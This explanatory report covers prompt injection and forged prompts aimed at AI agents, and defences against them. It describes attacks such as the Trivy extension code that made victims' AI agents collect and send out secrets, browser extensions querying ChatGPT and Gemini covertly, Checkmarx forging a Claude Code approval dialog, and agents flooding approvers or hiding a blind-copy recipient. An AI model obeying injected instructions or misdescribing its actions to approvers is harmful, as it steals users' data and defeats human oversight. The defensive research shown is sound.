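A similar attack in February 2026 used Trivy's extension for the code editor VS Code. Trivy is a program that searches software for security flaws. *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD, records that a compromised version of the extension contained code meant to make the victim's local AI agent collect sensitive information and send it out. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) adds that the attackers refined the malicious code in a second version. VPN Central's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* lists five targets, including Claude, Codex and GitHub's Copilot, and dates the two releases to 27 and 28 February. The marketplace removed both on the 28th.

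The Trivy requests would have passed the same checks as the Nx requests, since the victims' installed tools sent both. These reports describe what the code was designed to do and give no number of victims, so they are weaker evidence of harm than the Nx data. But they do show that attackers used the method again and targeted more tools. In the same month, according to Cyber Daily, researchers identified SANDWORM_MODE, an npm worm designed to exploit AI coding assistants.

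### Prompts that enter through the browser

A browser extension can produce a false prompt without running any program outside the browser. LayerX built two demonstrations of this in 2025, described in its *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks*. In one, an extension sent its own questions to ChatGPT in the background, passed the answers to an outside server and deleted the conversation so that it did not appear in the user's history. In the other, an extension used the Gemini panel in Google's office software to retrieve information from the user's emails, contacts and shared documents, even when the panel was closed.

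Both extensions acted through pages where the user was already logged in, so the services received valid credentials from a genuine page in a genuine browser. If the page had signed each prompt, it would have signed the attacker's text. Requiring a touch or key press would have stopped the background questions, unless the extension could imitate one. It might not stop an extension that changes a prompt the user is about to send, because the user does press Enter.

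A server also cannot simply reject text that an extension has inserted. LayerX names three extensions that seem legitimate and write to the prompt box as part of their normal function: Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder. A user who picks "Pay this month's plumbing invoice" from a list of saved prompts wants the extension to insert that sentence.

LayerX sells protection against malicious extensions, and these were demonstrations rather than attacks by criminals. The firm says 99% of business users have at least one extension installed, which indicates how many people could be exposed but doesn't measure how many extensions are malicious.

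The security firm Koi found a flaw, disclosed in 2026, that let any website send prompts to Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome as if the user had written them. The extension had over 3 million users. The attack worked without malicious software on the victim's computer, since the user only had to visit the site. Claude could then read the person's files or send emails in their name. Koi demonstrated this with a test site and does not report that criminals used the flaw.

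Here the extension was genuine, the user had logged in and nobody had stolen a key, so Anthropic's server could have recognised the prompt as false only from its contents. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January Anthropic fixed it in the client by releasing a version of the extension that accepts such messages only from Claude's own website.

That left another route into the extension open. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* reports that LayerX later found that any other Chrome extension could run commands in it. The Claude extension checked where a command came from, but not which code issued it. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, researchers got around the first fix within a day, and both flaws are now closed.

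### A draft standard and the device it depends on

The Nx victims' computers briefly held evidence that could have exposed the false prompts. The operating system could have recorded that an installation script, not a person at the keyboard, had started the AI tool. The request did not include that information when it left the computer.

Jiang and colleagues base their draft on this kind of evidence. They submitted it as individuals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft has no official standing and defines no message format, and its June 2026 version expires on 24 December. It is useful because it separates two problems that are easy to confuse.

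In the first case, which they call origin spoofing, a malicious app creates a request that appears to come from the user or a legitimate app. For example, malware might submit "Pay the £780 invoice" in the user's name. Their proposed remedy is a verifiable link between the request and whoever really produced it.

A request can be unauthorised even when its source is correctly identified. A game might ask the assistant for a payment under its own name, or a legitimate agent might start a payment at 3 a.m. without the user's consent. So besides identifying the source, the system must check whether that source may request the service and, for actions with serious or irreversible effects, obtain the user's explicit consent.

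Jiang and colleagues propose that the device make these checks, while the evidence still exists, and attach a statement of its decision, called an admission assertion, to the request. The system that carries out the action would check the statement again before acting. They prefer this to relying on checks by the systems the request passes through, since "a malicious hop will not honestly validate itself".

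The user's device is also a hop. An attacker who controls the component that writes the admission assertion can falsely state that the user was present and agreed to pay £780. The server can verify who signed the statement, but it can't observe the user to check whether it is true. The draft's scenario avoids this problem by placing the malicious app alongside a client that still works properly.

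Privacy protections make a false prompt harder to detect. Jiang and colleagues recommend that the device send a general decision instead of detailed information about its state or the user's past behaviour. This protects users from unnecessary surveillance, but it also gives the server less information that might reveal a contradiction.

The proposal still improves on the arrangement the Nx attackers exploited, where whoever started an AI tool could turn off its requests for approval. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems are easy to bypass when the agent decides whether to ask for approval and the receiver doesn't require it. Under their design, the system that makes the payment would refuse a request with no record of consent, so malware that skipped the approval step would have to forge that record. Forging it is impossible if the malware can't reach the component that records consent.

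One way to keep the check outside the client is to have the operating system do it, since it can observe apps from outside. In *From Observations to Authorized Actions*, Ahn and Lee (2026) tested part of this idea on Android, for agents that read other apps' screens and act for the user. Android identifies the app making a request but not the source of the text in it, so a message copied from an advertisement and one from the user can arrive under the same identity. Ahn and Lee modified Android to record which apps an agent had recently read, and to block actions such as sending messages if any of those apps was untrusted.

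In Ahn and Lee's test runs, the monitor blocked every attempted attack message. It also withheld harmless messages after the agent had read untrusted content, and it carried old records into a later task that involved no such content. The records showed what the agent had read, but not which words had ended up in the message. Ahn and Lee also assume that the operating system is sound, so an attacker who controls Android could falsify the record.

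Moving the check into secure hardware would protect it from the operating system, but the chip has less information about what the user did. The operating system may have access to which window was open and which program supplied the text. A chip that signs any hash the software gives it can't determine whether the amount in the original text is £180 or £780, or who typed it. That would require a direct connection between the chip and the user, through a button, sensor or screen that malware can't control.

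## Trusted input and trusted display: evidence from the person

In computer security, a trusted path is a direct connection between a person and trusted code that other software on the machine can neither read nor alter. The idea predates AI assistants. Langweg and Kristiansen's *Extending the Trusted Path in Client-Server Interaction* takes its definition from American government criteria for secure computers, which add that untrusted software must not be able to imitate the path. For example, ordinary Windows programs can't intercept Ctrl+Alt+Del, so a user who presses it before logging on can be fairly sure that the password box is genuine.

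Researchers have built trusted paths out of buttons, sensors, keyboards and screens. A button can give a server evidence that somebody acted, but evidence of what that person wanted requires a protected keyboard or screen.

### A touch on a security key

WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, is the most widely available way to prove user presence. Its third version became a formal recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium on 25 August 2026. The user's private key is in an authenticator, such as a USB security key or the secure hardware in a phone. The server sends a random challenge, and the browser puts it in a short record, c, with the website's address. The authenticator waits for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN and then computes

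σ = Sign(SK, A ‖ SHA-256(c))

where SK is the private key. A contains a hash of the website's name, a counter and two flags. One flag means that a person was present. The other means that the authenticator checked who it was, for example by fingerprint.

A valid signature shows that someone used this authenticator to answer this challenge. Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys, writes that online authentication was designed to establish whether people are who they say they are, a purpose that doesn't include establishing what they want.

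A server could tie the touch to one request by using a hash of the request's text and a nonce as the challenge. But the authenticator never receives the text and often has no screen, so the person still relies on the web page to see what they are approving. Malware on the user's laptop can submit "Pay the £780 invoice from Hill Plumbing", receive a challenge for it and display "£180" next to the request for a touch. The user expects to be asked for a touch, so they touch the key, which produces a valid signature for the £780 request.

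The first version of WebAuthn had an optional feature for showing a transaction on the authenticator. The major browsers didn't implement it, and the next version dropped it. A related standard, Secure Payment Confirmation, has the browser display the payee and amount and include both in the signed data. The web page doesn't control this display, but malware that controls the browser or the operating system can still falsify it.

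Malware does still need a real touch for each signature, as long as the authenticator and its sensor are sound.

### Recent typing as evidence

People would soon tire of touching a security key for every message. In 2009, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried in *Not-a-Bot* to infer the user's presence from ordinary use of the computer. A small program called the attester runs in the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, and receives key presses and mouse clicks before the operating system does. When an email program wants to send a message, it requests a signature from the attester. If the user typed or clicked recently enough, the attester signs a hash of the message, and the receiving server checks the signature.

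The server has to trust the attester, the hypervisor, the input devices and the Trusted Platform Module that checks the attester when the computer starts. It doesn't have to trust the operating system or the email program.

Gummadi and colleagues estimated the attester's benefits using a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 PCs at Intel, along with recorded spam and attack traffic. They assumed that spammers would adapt as fully as the system's rules allowed. Even so, the attester would have cut the spam getting past a filter by 92%, and the filter would have flagged no legitimate email.

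These figures depend on spammers needing to send many messages. The attester detects when a key was pressed but not why, so malware can wait until the user types anything and then submit its own text. The attester limits this by issuing email signatures at least a second apart. This seriously hinders someone sending tens of thousands of messages, but not someone who needs a single £780 payment. The Nx malware could have got past such a check by waiting for the developer's next key press before starting the AI tool.

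Gummadi and colleagues considered having the attester take over the screen and ask the user about each message. They thought this would give the best evidence but rejected it because users who are asked too often learn to click OK every time. They also considered comparing the message with recent keystrokes, but this proved too complicated because people switch windows, delete words and paste text over what they have typed.

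### Capturing what the user typed

*Gyrus* (Jang, Chung and colleagues, 2014) reads the finished text from the screen, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the message from keystrokes. The paper illustrates the need for this with malware that turns a $2 payment to a friend into a $2,000 payment to a stranger. The user's click on the payment button is genuine either way, so a check that the user is present doesn't catch the change.

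Gyrus runs Windows inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and keeps its trusted code outside. It handles a message in four steps:

1. A helper program inside Windows reads the text boxes through an interface meant for screen readers. Malware could falsify its reports.
2. The trusted code draws its own copy of each text box over the original, filled with the text that the helper reported. If the helper reports £780, the user sees £780 and can correct it.
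3. When the user clicks "Send", the trusted code receives the click from the mouse and records the displayed text as approved.
4. A monitor outside Windows lets the message onto the network only if its text matches the approved text.

The user does no extra work, because people already look at what they type and correct it. If text changes after it has scrolled out of view, the trusted code turns the border of the box red.

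Jang and colleagues tested Gyrus against three malware programs that send spam and against scripts planted in Gmail, Facebook and PayPal pages, and it blocked every attack. None of these attacks was designed to defeat Gyrus. Jang and colleagues argue from the design that an attacker who targeted it could do little more than send the user's own words too early or in the wrong field, but this holds only if the hypervisor, the trusted code and the hardware remain uncompromised. With Gyrus running, typed text took 39 milliseconds on average to appear.

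Gyrus also needs a description of each application's buttons, text boxes and network messages. A thief who has the user's password can log in from a computer without Gyrus, so the server would need proof of which computer sent a request.

*Fidelius* (Eskandarian, Cogan and colleagues, 2018) puts part of the trusted path outside the computer, in one small device between the keyboard and the computer and another between the computer and the monitor. When the user selects a protected field, the first device encrypts each keystroke for an enclave, a region of an Intel processor that the operating system can't read. The enclave puts the form together, signs it and encrypts it for the server. It also sends an encrypted image of the field to the second device, which adds it to the picture sent to the monitor. The operating system carries all this data but can't read it or change it without being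 detected.

The second device reserves a strip at the bottom of the screen for the names of the website and the current field. If malware swapped the labels for "amount" and "account number", the strip would still show the correct label.

In the Fidelius prototype, a character took 201.8 milliseconds to appear after a key press, not counting the time to send data to and from the two devices. Most of the delay came from the improvised display hardware. Fidelius also relies on users to check that indicator lights are on before typing anything secret, but Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge research showing that people often ignore such lights.

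Fidelius depends on the keyboard, monitor, added devices and enclave all being secure. Eskandarian and colleagues considered Intel's enclave technology, SGX, too vulnerable at the time but expected Intel to improve it. Intel later dropped SGX from new processors for desktops and laptops, the machines Fidelius was meant to protect.

*SGXIO* (Weiser and Werner, 2017) avoids extra devices by using a small hypervisor. The hypervisor reserves the keyboard and screen for trusted drivers, which exchange encrypted data with an enclave in an app, such as a banking app. The bank can check this setup remotely before accepting a payment, but it has to trust the processor, the hypervisor, the drivers and the app's enclave. The check must also be tied to one particular computer, to stop malware from relaying a valid report from another machine.

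Weiser and Werner support their design with a security analysis rather than trials with users or malware. They point out that a person can't check a cryptographic report, so the screen needs some sign of the trusted path that the operating system can't fake.

### What you see is what you sign

A user with a trusted display doesn't need a trusted keyboard. Langweg and Kristiansen build on an earlier result that trusted output plus one bit of trusted input is equivalent to trusted input. In their system, the user fills in an ordinary form, which malware may change. The server stores what it receives and sends it back to a protected display, along with a random value. If the user meant to pay £180 but the display shows £780, the user stops. If the amount is correct, the user enters a one-time code that corresponds to the random value. The payment doesn't go through without that code, whatever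 malware types into the form.

The single bit is the user's yes or no, which the random value ties to this one payment.

Users also have to be able to tell the real display from a fake. In Langweg and Kristiansen's design, the server shows a private animation that the user received at registration, which a fake wouldn't contain. The display runs on the user's PC and depends on an intact copy of Windows, so an attacker who controls the operating system could defeat it.

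Their method follows the principle of "what you see is what you sign", which requires a signature to cover exactly what the signer was shown. The code that draws the text must supply the same text for signing. Otherwise, even if the screen and signing key are in the same device, software can display one text and pass another to the key, producing a valid signature for something the user never saw.

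The text must also have only one reading. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computers, includes characters that take up no space on a screen but can be read by a language model. An attacker could use them to hide an instruction after the words "Pay the £180 invoice". The user would see only those words but sign the hidden instruction too. A confirmation screen for prompts would have to remove such characters or make them visible.

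European law applies a similar principle to online payments. Under its dynamic linking requirement, which took effect in September 2019, a bank that must verify the payer for an online payment must also show them the amount and the payee. The approval code must be specific to both, and changing either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the displayed details against tampering. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees.

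A code that the customer approved for £180 to Hill Plumbing therefore can't authorise £780. The rules exempt some small payments and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted. They don't require a separate device, so a bank can show the details in an app on the phone that started the payment, provided the bank guards against a compromised phone. How well the rules work against malware depends on those precautions.

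### Separate devices

A device with its own screen can display a payment correctly even if the computer is completely compromised. *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel* (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008) describes one such device, the ZTIC, which IBM researchers designed for online banking. It plugs into a USB port and is about the size of a memory stick, according to ERCIM News' *A Banking Server's Display on Your Key Chain*. It has a small display and buttons to approve or reject a payment.

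The ZTIC device runs the encryption software itself, so the bank's secure connection ends in the device and the PC only passes on encrypted data. Malware on the PC can still change the amount from £180 to £780, but the bank then sends £780 to the device's display. This works only if the bank and the device remain uncompromised and the customer reads the display.

In *IntegriScreen*, Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues (2020) cite earlier research on bank authorisation to argue that people who repeatedly confirm payments stop reading all the details. They tried to automate this check by having a phone's camera watch the computer screen.

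The user fills in a web form on a computer with a phone's camera pointed at the screen. The phone reads the text and sends its own copy to the server, which accepts the request only if that copy matches the one from the computer. To change £180 to £780, malware would have to display £780 on the screen, where the user might notice it.

Malware could change a field while the user is looking elsewhere. The phone therefore accepts changes only to the highlighted field, and only while the camera detects moving hands. A changed field must stay highlighted for at least two seconds in total. The phone also downloads a description of the form and checks every label and field against it. The label checks stop an attack that Gyrus allows, in which malware alters the words around a text box. Sluganovic and colleagues give the example of a doctor who enters a drug dose in the wrong unit because malware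 has changed the label.

In scripted tests, the phone detected 91 of 92 changes made to a field outside the highlighted one during typing, and all 100 changes made while the form was loading. The researchers then had 15 people enter bank payments on a compromised computer. Together, the participants and the phone stopped 51 of 56 attacks. The most effective attack changed three characters of an account number while the participant was copying it from another source, and 3 of the 15 participants missed it.

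That is a high failure rate for the field that determines where the money goes. Bank customers might do worse, because participants had read in their instructions that the app protected against malware and would sound a warning, although the researchers didn't tell them there would be attacks. IntegriScreen also fails if the attacker controls both the phone and the computer.

### Android Protected Confirmation

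Google built a trusted display into a phone in 2018. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* describes how an app passes a short statement to protected code, such as "Send £180 to Hill Plumbing?" The protected code shows the statement on the screen and waits for an answer. If the user agrees, the app can use a special key in the phone to sign the statement and a nonce from the server. The key signs only statements that the user has confirmed, and the server can check this from the key's certificate.

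The guarantee is meant to hold even if an attacker has compromised the core of Android, provided that the protected code and the firmware of the display and the touch controls remain uncompromised. The server must also read the statement it gets back, because an app can attach data that the user never saw. If the amount is £180 in the statement but £780 in the attached data, the user has approved only £180.

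The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation implementation* doesn't allow notifications to cover the display, and it requires the phone to ignore input for the first second so that the user can react to an unexpected request. The text and attached data can take up at most 6,144 bytes, enough for roughly 1,000 English words, but the practical limit is much lower because the phone must cancel the request if the whole text doesn't fit on the screen at once.

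Google (2023) announced that the Swiss bank UBS planned to try the system that year with customers who had Pixel 6 or 7 phones. Ciudad's *Google baraja retirar una protección de Android para las transacciones* (2024) reported that few other phones ever supported the system and that Google was preparing to withdraw it.

Android's engineers have since deprecated Protected Confirmation, which means that they advise against using it and may remove it. The Android Open Source Project's *Deprecating the aidl for Android Protected Confirmation* explains that each phone maker had to write and maintain its own protected display code, and that few app developers used the feature. The notice instead recommends keys that work only after a fingerprint or password check, which it describes as less secure. These keys have the same gap as WebAuthn, since ordinary software still controls what the user sees.

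Android Protected Confirmation hasn't quite disappeared. Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, updated in February 2026, still explains how to use it and contains no deprecation warning. The omission may be an oversight, because OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* records that engineers removed one such warning to fix an "inadvertent partial deprecation". An AI service could accept these confirmations from phones that still produce them, but couldn't require them of all users.

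### What a person could confirm in a prompt

"Pay the £180 invoice from Hill Plumbing" suits a trusted display because the sentence fits on any screen and the user knows the right amount and payee without looking them up. The account number is harder to check. If the invoice is fraudulent, the number on the display will match the one on the invoice, so the user needs a copy from somewhere else, such as an earlier bill.

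Most prompts contain far more text. At 240 words a minute, a person would need almost three and a half hours to read a 50,000-word request. Codex may send hundreds of requests for one task, and asking the user to approve each one would produce the automatic clicking that Gummadi and colleagues feared.

Long prompts are a problem for trusted input too. Gyrus works when the text on the screen corresponds in a simple way to the text on the network. It could check that the user's sentence appears unchanged in a Codex request, but it could not check the surrounding instructions, tool descriptions and file contents, because the user never typed or saw them.

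Here is what a person could realistically confirm in each part of a prompt:

| Part of the prompt | What the user could confirm | What the user couldn't judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short typed instruction | The exact words | Whether the model will interpret them correctly |
| Pasted text | That they meant to include it, and where they copied it from | Every line of a long passage |
| Dictated instruction | A short transcript | Whether the recording is unaltered |
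| Attached file | That they chose this file | Hidden text and small changes |
| Earlier turns | A recent decision, such as a change of bank details | The whole conversation, word for word |
| Developer's instructions and tool descriptions | Usually nothing | Whether they are genuine and safe |
| Results from tools | Usually nothing, except a key fact such as an amount | Whether they are complete and true |

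Jang and colleagues suggest recording a hash of a file's contents when the user selects it. Malware then couldn't substitute another invoice unnoticed, although an invoice that was fraudulent from the start would still pass the check. A developer's signature is better evidence for the standing instructions than the approval of a user who has never read them.

Dictation bypasses a protected keyboard. A trusted path would have to start at the microphone, which Gummadi and colleagues mention as a possible extension of Not-a-Bot. Software would still have to transcribe the speech, and it may turn "eighteen" into "eighty". The user can catch such a mistake by reading the transcript on a trusted display. Someone who is blind or driving would need a trusted way to hear it. Android's confirmation screen may be unavailable when accessibility services are running, so it could exclude some of the people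 who rely most on dictation.

Even if the user confirms their own words, a false account number elsewhere in the prompt can divert the payment. Showing the user the payment the assistant is about to make, including the amount, payee and account number, is more useful. These details are much shorter than the prompt, and they reflect any changes caused by false text.

When an agent handles invoices at 3 a.m. while the user is asleep, nobody is there to confirm a payment. A touch sensor or confirmation screen would delay the payment until the user woke, and Not-a-Bot would detect no recent typing. The agent can wait until morning or act within limits the user approved the day before.

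## Signed approval of an exact action or of limits set in advance

Before a bank pays Hill Plumbing, it needs to know whether the customer agreed to that payment. Verifying the prompt doesn't establish this, because a genuine prompt can still lead to the wrong payment if the attached PDF contains an injected instruction. And if a forged prompt leads to a false amount, the customer loses no money as long as they see the amount and refuse it before the money moves.

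An agent pays an invoice through a tool call, a structured request in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an amount, a payee and an account number. A person can check those few fields much more easily than a whole prompt. Software can put them in a standard form, show them to the user, hash them and compare the hash with that of the call that later runs.

The user can sign the exact action shortly before it happens. If they will be asleep at the time, they can sign limits beforehand, such as a maximum amount. Either kind of signed statement is called a mandate.

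### Approvals that a compromised agent can produce

Many agents already ask the user before doing something risky. The question often appears in the agent's own window, in words supplied by the agent or its tools, so whoever influences the agent may influence the question too. In *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* (HITL stands for "human in the loop"), the security firm Checkmarx reports that in 2025 it got Claude Code to show a harmless-looking approval dialog for a harmful command. Checkmarx also found a display flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but in its test the flaw took effect only after the user had answered.

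Neither company treated the reported problems as vulnerabilities. Anthropic classed the reports as informative and outside its threat model. Microsoft replied that the behaviour required several unusual actions by the user, and that it expects people to run only code they have reviewed and trust. This division of responsibility is defensible, but it makes a click on such a dialog weak evidence of what the person wanted.

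In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect the user. An attacker who has taken over the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. They define the agent to include the model, its tools, the chat window, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. A passkey on the same laptop as the agent therefore fails the first condition, even though it would count as a second factor for an ordinary login.

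Most familiar kinds of approval fail too. An attacker who controls the chat can answer "yes" in it. If the agent writes the approval request sent to the user's phone, the user approves the agent's description of the action, which may be false. A one-time code doesn't specify an action, so an attacker can use it to approve a different action from the one the user intended. Approval for a whole session covers whatever the agent does next in that session.

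### A card written from the call

Kodathala and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a compromised agent to email a report to their boss. The agent adds a blind copy to an address the attacker controls and omits it from an otherwise accurate description of the email. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read a card generated from the actual call, which listed both recipients.

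Their system, called ASU for Agent Step-Up, produces such a card in five steps:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway on a separate computer. The gateway rejects arguments it doesn't recognise, puts the rest in a standard form and hashes the result.
2. The gateway applies a policy that allows the call, refuses it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores it and gives the agent only a reference number.
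3. The user opens the gateway's page on their phone. The page shows a card written from the stored call, with any explanation from the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that includes the hash of the call.
5. The gateway checks the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent has meanwhile submitted different arguments, the gateway refuses to run anything.

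The challenge is

c = SHA-256(J(t, h, i, n, g))

where t is a fixed label, h the hash of the call, i the reference number, n a nonce and g the hash of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time. J writes the values as JSON in one fixed form, so two different sets of values can't produce the same text.

Suppose the assistant is about to pay Hill Plumbing £780, which is the wrong amount. The approval card shows the user £780 whether the error came from malware on the laptop, a router, a hidden line in the PDF or an entry in the assistant's memory. As with any trusted display, the user may still approve a fraudulent invoice, but the gateway can at least warn that it has never paid this account.

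The card also has to withstand attempts to disguise the call. The gateway makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values with a warning and lists every recipient in the title. It displays the agent's argument names separately from its own labels, since an agent could otherwise name an argument "Verified by client". It shows the type of each value so two different calls can't produce the same card.

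Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. It confirmed that at most one action runs under each approval. It also confirmed that the user approved whatever action runs, under three assumptions:

- The user decides from the card's trusted fields and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the person who holds the phone can register its first passkey.
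- The page on the phone shows the card that belongs to the challenge being signed.

When the researchers removed any one assumption, Tamarin found an attack. The last assumption is necessary because a passkey, like a security key, doesn't display what it signs. If the page is dishonest, the signature still proves that the phone's key signed this call, but not that the user saw the call.

### What the tests found

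The researchers built nine approval designs into the same gateway to compare them on equal terms. They ran 27,108 scripted trials with a fully compromised agent. They also used 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack from AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injected instructions.

The study simulated people with programs that had assumed error rates, and it used the language models to represent the automated reviewers that some companies now use. Its threat model excluded compromised phones.

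The clearest result came from linking the approval to the call, as ASU does. An agent that changed the arguments after approval succeeded every time when the user had approved only a session, but never under ASU. This follows almost directly from the design, because the gateway runs its own stored copy of the call.

In AgentDojo tests where the agent described the action the user expected but requested the attacker's, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver read the agent's description and 3% of the time when the approver read ASU's card. The attacks that still succeeded with the card all used actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. The simulated approver checked every field against the user's task, which no person would do reliably, so 3% is a best case.

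A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation did no better with the card than without it, and 54% of the attacks still succeeded. Removing the explanation from the card reduced the success rate to 5%. Showing the explanation to human users may therefore be a mistake, though only a study with people could show how often they rely on it.

Showing only an amount and payee, as in classical transaction signing, also let attacks through. With a simulated approver who made occasional errors and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% for the full card. The shorter display hid details such as the body of an email or an extra recipient. Payments have few such details, but many other actions have more.

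The 15 language models, from nine companies, judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Reading the agent's description, they caught 30% of the attacks and refused no harmless requests. With the card, they caught 98% of the attacks but refused 16% of the harmless requests. The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which total variation distance limits, rose from 30 to 82 percentage points. Part of this improvement was unavoidable because one attack and one harmless request had identical descriptions, so no approver could have told them apart by description.

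The 16% false-alarm rate is probably inflated, because 88 of the 103 refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had put where the body of a message should have been. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. All of these figures come from 34 examples the researchers wrote themselves, so they are better evidence that the source of the text matters than of how a model would perform in ordinary use.

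ASU was much less effective against flooding, in which the agent keeps sending requests until the user approves a bad one. Flooding always succeeded against the simulated approver when the gateway set no limits. When the gateway limited how many requests could wait at once and locked the agent out after three refusals, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. That is close to the 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that an approver who misses a bad request 20% of the time will approve at least one of three. The rate for people could be higher or lower, since the 20% is an assumption and each setting had only 20 trials.

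Asking for approval less often doesn't necessarily help. In a simulation where each question made the approver more likely to approve the next, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that no longer needed approval. The ranking of the three policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue.

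Using a separate phone brought no measurable gain in the experiments. A trusted confirmation box on the agent's own computer matched ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed for reasons unrelated to the phone. But no experiment let the attacker control the computer's display, so the phone's main advantage remains untested. It should help when malware changes £780 to £180 on the computer's screen. The phone also provides a signature that an outsider can check later.

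### How existing agent software handles approval

Kodathala and colleagues also examined ten toolkits that developers use to build agents. In eight approval mechanisms, they could test whether the action carried out matched the one approved. Three kept the approved arguments intact, one did so unless an attacker could edit its stored sessions, and four let the arguments change after approval. OpenAI's Agents SDK was among those that passed, because it rejected a resumed task whose arguments differed from the approved ones.

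None of the seven toolkits tested for flooding limited the number of requests in a run. In five of them, a single model turn could raise 20 requests at once. The researchers judged that no toolkit produced a signed record that an outsider could use to confirm an approval. These are default behaviours, and a developer can add several of the missing protections.

One test involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. MCP lets a tool's server ask the user a question through a form. The researchers set up two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. Both produced the same question, and both went through after the user's client answered "accept". The standard already tells developers to handle sensitive requests differently, by sending the user to a web page outside the client.

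Microsoft's published design for approving agents' actions did best of the outside systems. Its approval covers a hash of the whole action, so changing the action afterwards invalidated the approval. However, it accepted 50 pending requests because it leaves limits on their number to the surrounding software.

ASU lets a user tick "allow similar" to avoid repeated questions. The permission keeps recipients and accounts fixed but can allow the amount to vary up to a maximum. In the tests, this helped a fairly attentive approver, who had fewer chances to miss a changed recipient. With a careless approver, the success rate of one attack rose from 30% to 70% because a single careless approval also covered later actions. Any limit that a user signs in advance involves the same trade-off.

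### Three signatures for a racket and some balls

Two designs for signed limits come from the payments industry. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and Mastercard maintains Verifiable Intent. Both were contributed to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy "a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". Three layers of signatures connect the user's card to the purchase.

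The company that provides the payment credential signs the bottom layer, which lasts about a year. This layer contains the public key of the user's device and details such as the user's email address and the last four digits of the card.

The user's device signs the middle layer, which limits this purchase to a maximum of $300, the approved merchant and the permitted items. The layer also contains the agent's public key, so another program that copied the limits couldn't use them. It is valid for between 24 hours and 30 days.

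The agent signs the top layer once it has chosen the goods. If it chooses a racket for $249 and balls for $30, it signs one statement for the payment network, with the $279 total, and another for the merchant, with the contents of the basket. Both include the same hash of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment approval to a different purchase. The statements expire after about five minutes.

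Each layer names the key that must sign the next, so a verifier can follow the chain from the purchase back to the credential provider, and then check that $279 is within the limit and that Tennis Warehouse is an approved merchant. The format also lets the agent reveal only some of the signed fields, so the merchant, for example, can check the basket without seeing limits that concern only the payment network.

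If the user is present to approve the final basket, they sign it directly, so the agent's layer is unnecessary. Mastercard's example is "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99".

Code enforces the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase. The product's name, brand, colour and size are for information only, so if the user's wish for a red racket in a child's size appears only in those fields, the agent can buy a blue adult racket and still pass every check. Mastercard defines the design's purpose more narrowly than its name suggests, as evidence that an agent stayed "within the scope delegated by a human user".

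### How AP2 divides the work

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* similarly uses an open mandate to set limits for a later purchase and a closed mandate to approve one exact purchase. Each has two parts, a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. The verifier receives closed mandates for every purchase. If the user was absent, the agent signs these and also presents the open mandates the user approved.

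The merchant first signs a description of the final basket, B. The closed mandates then have to satisfy

transaction ID = checkout hash = H(B)

where the transaction ID is in the payment mandate and the checkout hash is in the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the hash with the basket it signed and checks the user's limits on the goods. The company that supplies the payment credential checks the limits on the payment, as does the card network if one is involved. Ordinary code must make these checks, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to customers. A verifier that doesn't recognise one of the limits must treat it as failed, so an agent can't escape a limit by finding a merchant with outdated software.

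The AP2 protocol's *Security and Privacy Considerations* states that preventing prompt injection is currently infeasible and that developers must treat every language model and agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent may still choose a bad product, but the limits are supposed to restrict how bad the result can be.

The agent nevertheless writes the mandate that the user signs. When the user will be absent, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back its interpretation of what to buy and the user to confirm it, for example with a fingerprint. The merchant can also ask the user to return if the request is too vague to fulfil.

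The user approves the mandate on what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, a screen that must be controlled by ordinary code, with no language model involved. This prevents a confused or manipulated model from rewriting the screen, but doesn't protect it from malware. AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows the surface to be another part of the agent company's app. On a compromised phone, the screen could show a £200 limit while the user approves one of £2,000. The surface is a trusted display in the sense of Fidelius or the ZTIC only if the attacker can't control the device it runs on.

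Even on an uncompromised device, the signing software must check that what it shows matches what it signs. In a published AP2 example, the agent's request contains the confirmation screen's text and the mandate as separate objects, both with a price of $150. If the software displayed the text without comparing the two, an agent could show $150 and obtain a signature for a larger amount.

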